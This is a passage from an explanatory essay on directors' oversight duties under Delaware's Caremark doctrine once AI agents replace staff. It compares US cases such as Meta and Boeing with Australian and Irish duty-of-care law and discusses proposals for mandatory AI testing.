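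Shapira thinks wilful blindness is worst at very large companies, whose leaders have more to gain from ignorance and more layers of staff to hide behind. AI could bring the same problem to small companies. The online pharmacy has 300 agents between its directors and the prescriptions, so the directors can be as remote from the work as Walmart's.

Deliberate ignorance is harder to prove once a board has some kind of reporting system. Judges have to infer it from outward signs. According to Shapira, the main ones are how central the risk was, how closely earlier warnings matched the eventual problem, and how clear the law was. These signs apply equally well when a machine did the work.

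### Too few warnings or too many

The second premise is partly true, since replacing employees with AI removes people who might have complained to a director or a regulator. But Shapira also expects AI to produce more warnings. Monitoring systems search huge amounts of data for anything unusual, so after almost any future disaster, shareholders will be able to find an alert that seems to have predicted it. Courts will have to decide which alerts were red flags. Under the Boeing ruling, having many weak warnings protects directors almost as well as having none. A clear report that the monitoring system itself is failing would put them at much greater legal risk.

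A narrower version of the critic's argument still holds. A board that buys a plausible monitoring system, sincerely trusts it and asks few questions is very unlikely to be liable. With human staff, the same board would be more likely to hear something it could not ignore. AI therefore widens the protection that Delaware law already gives to honest but careless directors. Disagreement about the bad-faith standard is mostly about whether those directors should have that protection.

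### Does AI change the standard or only the proof?

Matera would keep the bad-faith standard. He thinks AI changes only how directors show good faith. A judge can ask whether the directors tried to understand what the system was for, had someone validate it and arranged for bad news to reach them, without having to evaluate the algorithm. All AI systems make some mistakes, so a standard that punished directors for each failure would make them insurers of the technology. Matera adds that opaque systems make good faith harder to demonstrate but also create more detailed records of who paid attention.

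Since the 2025 amendments, shareholders can rarely obtain logs or internal test results before they sue. If evidence becomes harder to get while the bad-faith standard stays the same, fewer valid claims will succeed, which affects shareholders much as a stricter standard would.

The law professor David Kershaw (2025), in *Where is the Care in Caremark?*, doubts that the standard is as subjective as Delaware judges describe it. Judges can't observe a director's state of mind, so they have to compare the director's conduct with what people expect of directors. Kershaw argues that an objective standard of care has shaped the duty of oversight from the start. He says this also explains why Delaware courts have become more willing in recent years to let claims proceed, even though they haven't announced a new rule. He wants the courts to acknowledge the role of this objective standard.

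If Kershaw is right, the law could become stricter about AI without judges changing its wording. Once most boards ask how many violations their systems miss, a director who never asked will seem less likely to have made an honest mistake. But judges could also become more lenient under the same wording, and directors cannot reliably predict which will happen.

### What has happened to Caremark claims

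Shapira writes that for two decades after 1996, judges dismissed most oversight claims early, and commentators called the doctrine a "toothless tiger". More claims have survived since the Blue Bell ruling in 2019, including one about faulty financial reporting and one about AmerisourceBergen's illegal repackaging of cancer drugs.

A claim that survives a motion to dismiss can still fail. In the repackaging case, a judge let the claims proceed in 2020. The company then appointed a special litigation committee, which decided to drop them. The judge accepted that decision in 2023, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2024.

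When Meta's directors settled a shareholder suit in July 2025, no shareholder had ever won a case by arguing that a board had failed completely at oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025). The suit concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Meta paid a $5 billion fine, and shareholders alleged that its leaders had ignored warnings and then used the company's money to protect themselves.

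The case took more than seven years. It involved 37 depositions and more than nine million pages of documents, according to *Case Study* by Scott+Scott, one of the shareholders' law firms. The firm says the case settled for $190 million in cash, plus changes to Meta's whistleblower programme, director independence standards and insider trading policies. Verus' *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy* reports that the court awarded the shareholders' lawyers about $53.6 million in fees and $4.4 million in expenses out of that sum. That leaves about $132 million for Meta.

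The $190 million is large for an oversight case, but it is 2.4% of the $8 billion the shareholders sought and 3.8% of the fine. Walmart's $123 million settlement was about 4% of what the company agreed to pay over opioids.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Meta settlement left the limits of liability unresolved. The Blue Bell trial has since finished, but the judge does not appear to have ruled.

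In *Oversizing Caremark* (2025), Yehonatan Shiman analyses every Delaware Caremark decision since the doctrine began. He concludes that its supposed revolution in directors' duties is "more rhetoric than reality", because courts rarely hold anyone liable. By "oversizing" he means that the doctrine's reputation has outgrown its effect in court. Other critics think the doctrine itself has gone too far. In a 2022 article that Shapira cites, the law professor Stephen Bainbridge called Caremark a mistake and argued against extending it to environmental and social risks.

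### Does rare liability still change what boards do?

The money at stake in oversight suits is probably a weak deterrent on its own. Suppose one suit in ten ends in a settlement, and each settlement recovers 4% of what the company lost. The average recovery per suit is then 0.4% of the loss, or $4 million on a $1 billion fine, and insurers often pay the settlements.

Directors may owe even less if breaking the law was profitable. Under the net-loss rule, a court subtracts the company's gains from its losses. If the debt collector's AI agent earned $80 million through illegal threats and the company paid a $50 million fine, the company would be $30 million better off. Directors who knowingly approved the threats might owe nothing. Shapira considers this rule outdated because it rewards profitable bad faith. Its defenders reply that without it, shareholders would keep the illegal profits and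 also recover the fine from the directors. Shapira mentions a proposal to avoid that windfall by paying the damages into a fund for the people the company harmed.

Directors who are sued also have to answer questions under oath, and the public may read their emails. DLA Piper thinks the fear of testifying may have helped to settle the Meta case. Law firms turn rulings into advice, so a judge who dismisses a suit can still influence other boards by describing what the directors did right.

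Shapira writes that boards now pay more attention to compliance than ever and document their discussions meticulously. Shiman, who is much less impressed by the Caremark doctrine, agrees that it has reshaped what boards do. But its effect is hard to separate from that of prosecutors, regulators and sentencing guidelines, which all push companies toward compliance too.

The settlement of the oversight suit over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes changed what its directors did by giving them a safety committee that met regularly. But the settlement did not prevent the door plug accident, and the committee's work helped defeat the suit that followed.

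Boards seem to be responding to AI in a similar way so far. Most discuss it, but few have set metrics for management's reports. Discussing AI takes little work and helps to rebut a claim that the board made no effort. Metrics are more likely than discussion to reveal a problem, and so to create a red flag.

The law also works slowly. Shapira notes that the cases after 2019 concerned conduct going back to the early 2010s. At that pace, if a board neglects its AI agents today, a judge might not consider that neglect until the mid-2030s, when the company will have replaced those agents many times.

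### What Australia and Ireland ask of directors

Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and officers to use the care that a reasonable person would use in their position at a company in the same circumstances, and proving a breach does not require proving bad faith. A public regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can sue directors, so a case does not depend on a shareholder satisfying a demand rule.

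The best-known case on what directors must read is about Centro, an owner of shopping centres, whose 2007 accounts classified roughly A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on managers and outside auditors. In 2011 a federal judge held that they had breached their duty, because they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice mistakes about debts they already knew of. He rejected the excuse that they had too much paperwork, because a board can control what it receives. The non-executive directors were not fined.

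A director who had read only an AI summary of Centro's accounts would have been at serious risk of liability. The reasoning in Centro suggests that directors should also read the reports about a model and notice if, for example, nobody has estimated how many violations it misses. The decision does not require them to understand the model's internal workings, which they cannot read.

Australia's most important recent case is about Star Entertainment, a casino operator that did business with Suncity, which brought in wealthy gamblers and had alleged criminal links. ASIC sued the whole board, and AICD's *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026) calls this the first such case about oversight of non-financial risk.

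In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee found that Star's former chief executive and its chief legal and risk officer had breached their duties. The chief executive had failed to deal properly with a KPMG report on weak money-laundering controls, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). The legal chief had failed to inform the board properly about Suncity. Two other executives had already admitted breaches. The former casino chief received a A$180,000 penalty and an 18-month ban from managing companies, and the finance chief received a A$60,000 penalty and a nine-month ban, according to HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026).

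All seven non-executive directors won, and ASIC did not appeal. AICD's *Star Entertainment Group judgment* reports that the judge looked at their roles, the information they had and how ASIC had argued its case, and that he warned against hindsight. The lawyers Seah and Marazita read the ruling as allowing non-executives to rely on management as long as they actively question what management tells them.

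A standard of reasonable care therefore does not solve the problem of directors' ignorance. At Star, the executives who had kept things from the board were held liable, but the non-executives were not. If AI agents had been filtering the money-laundering reports, there might have been no such executives to hold liable. ASIC would have had to sue whoever chose or supervised the agents, and it could have won by proving carelessness, a clear advantage over Delaware's bad-faith standard. IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence* describes the Governance Institute of Australia's advice that boards treat using AI agents as delegation rather than as a technology purchase. That would at least make it clearer who is supervising the agents.

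In his lecture *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, expects the duty of care to require directors to be familiar with how AI works and how their company uses it. He observes that some of the technology's designers apparently do not understand it, so he can hardly expect a director to explain why a model denied a particular claim. But a director could reasonably be expected to know which decisions the model makes, what could go wrong and who tests it.

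So far the stricter standard has had little visible effect on how boards describe their work. In April 2026, Bell's researchers found no mention of generative AI in the published board charters of Australia's 21 largest listed companies. But many of the companies reported training their directors in AI, and a charter is only weak evidence of what a board does.

Irish law is stricter about expertise. Under section 228 of the Companies Act 2014, a director must use the care of a reasonable person who has both the knowledge expected in that role and the director's own knowledge. A software engineer on an Irish board might therefore have to spot a flaw in a test that a retired banker could be excused for missing.

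Directors of larger Irish companies must state each year that they have arrangements for complying with tax law and parts of company law, or explain why they don't. The rule does not cover AI in general, but requiring a similar statement about AI would make it hard for directors to argue that they had never thought about it.

Strict duties matter less if nobody enforces them. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is mainly about whether boards may consider employees' interests when replacing them with AI, and compares the law in countries including Britain, Canada, New Zealand and India. It describes directors' duty to act in the company's best interests as "rarely enforced", and finds that employees have very few ways to enforce it. The article argues that public expectations and reputational damage also influence what boards do, much as Shapira argues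 about Delaware.

### Expertise, regulation and insurance

Some people would require boards to include an AI expert. Boeing's settlement, which required some directors to have relevant expertise, is a precedent. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that few directors have a background in technology, and argues that directors need to know enough to challenge management.

An expert can tell when a test is too easy or a vendor is being evasive, but she can't see information nobody has collected. A professor of machine learning on the insurer's board would not have known that the claims agents were misreading a new billing code unless someone had tested it. The other directors might also stop asking questions because they assume she is asking them. A board can get much of the same help from independent testers, whom it can replace more easily than a director as the technology changes.

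A different approach is to make the company pay for harm its AI causes, whatever the directors knew. A patient who loses cancer treatment needs compensation either way. If the company has to pay for every wrongful denial, it can't save money by failing to look for them. Regulators can also require tests before anyone is hurt and compare many companies that use the same model.

But shareholders bear the cost of fines, while the people who chose the system may keep their bonuses. Shapira argues that public enforcement rarely reaches senior individuals, and that large companies can influence their regulators. One of his examples is Duke Energy, which paid a $100 million fine after a burst pipe spilled toxic wastewater into a river. The company had helped finance the campaign of the politician who oversaw the environmental regulator. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court dismissed a suit against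 the directors, because the majority did not think a cosy relationship with a regulator showed bad faith. Strine, who had written the Massey ruling, dissented.

Insurers could help by charging more for untested agents or refusing to cover them. That works best when insurers have years of loss data, which they lack for new kinds of AI. Insurance can also make directors less careful, since it pays for many of their mistakes.

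The most promising change may be to require better information and leave the bad-faith standard alone. A law could require companies to have independent testers check any AI that makes important legal or safety decisions, and to send the results to the board. Some of the new AI statutes already require audits or incident reports, though mostly from frontier developers. A director who has received a report that the monitor misses half of all violations can't say she didn't know. Required testing would therefore answer the critic's second premise, and the first would matter less. But the tests would have to be honest and thorough, and they would not have helped the insurer's patients if the testers had again overlooked the billing code.

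### The costs of stricter liability

If directors could be liable for carelessness, judges would have to decide what a reasonable board would have asked about an AI system, usually after the system had caused a disaster. Shapira considers hindsight the biggest danger even under the present standard, because the business judgment rule does not protect a board that made no decision.

He also fears that boards will avoid fixing problems. Boeing's board set up a safety committee after the second crash, and the judge in the first Boeing case treated this as a sign that the board had lacked a proper system before. In the Walmart case, the reforms the company had promised in its opioid settlement helped shareholders in the same way. A board that expects this may prefer to pay a regulator more and promise fewer changes. With AI, it might also put off a useful test because the results would make the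 old system look bad.

Some capable people might refuse to become directors. ASIC, the Australian regulator, asked in *It’s tough being a director* whether the job was still worth the risk. Delaware's legislature acted on this worry in 1986 when it allowed exculpation clauses. But Australian companies have worked under a standard of reasonable care for many years and still fill their boards, though it is harder to know whether better candidates turned them down.

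Stricter liability could also delay AI that is safer than the people it replaces. Suppose a taxi company's human drivers would seriously injure ten people a year, and driverless cars would injure four. Shareholders may sue over the four injuries, but the directors would get no credit for preventing the other six. A cautious board might therefore keep the human drivers. But a duty of care could also encourage adoption, because a reasonable board might have to choose the safer system. Bell, borrowing another scholar's phrase, suggests that avoiding AI is no longer an option for boards.

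Finally, companies can leave Delaware for states where directors are harder to hold liable. Nevada's corporation statute makes directors liable for damages only if their breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Deliberately neglecting oversight might count as intentional misconduct, but carelessness would not. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake for shareholders who bring derivative suits. The minimum can be as high as 3% of the shares, which is $3 billion at a company worth $100 billion.

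Tesla and Dropbox have left Delaware, and Meta was considering leaving before its trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court*. Corporate fees provide about a quarter of Delaware's budget, so its legislators have a strong reason to keep companies happy. In March 2025, they passed a bill in response to companies' threats to leave. The law firm Skadden considers the 2026 Boeing dismissal especially significant because other states have been telling companies that Delaware is too hard on directors.

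Leaving Delaware has also become easier to defend in court. Shareholders of TripAdvisor argued that its directors wanted to move the company to Nevada to reduce their own risk of liability. In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to that decision because the shareholders had not identified any particular claim that the move would harm (Manwaring, Carroll and Lagoumis, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery and Delaware Supreme Court Top 10 Cases*). If Delaware adopted a stricter duty for AI, a board could probably propose a move to Nevada in the same way, provided it acted before anything went wrong. The company would still have to follow any federal law that required AI testing, and any state law that applied to every company doing business in that state.
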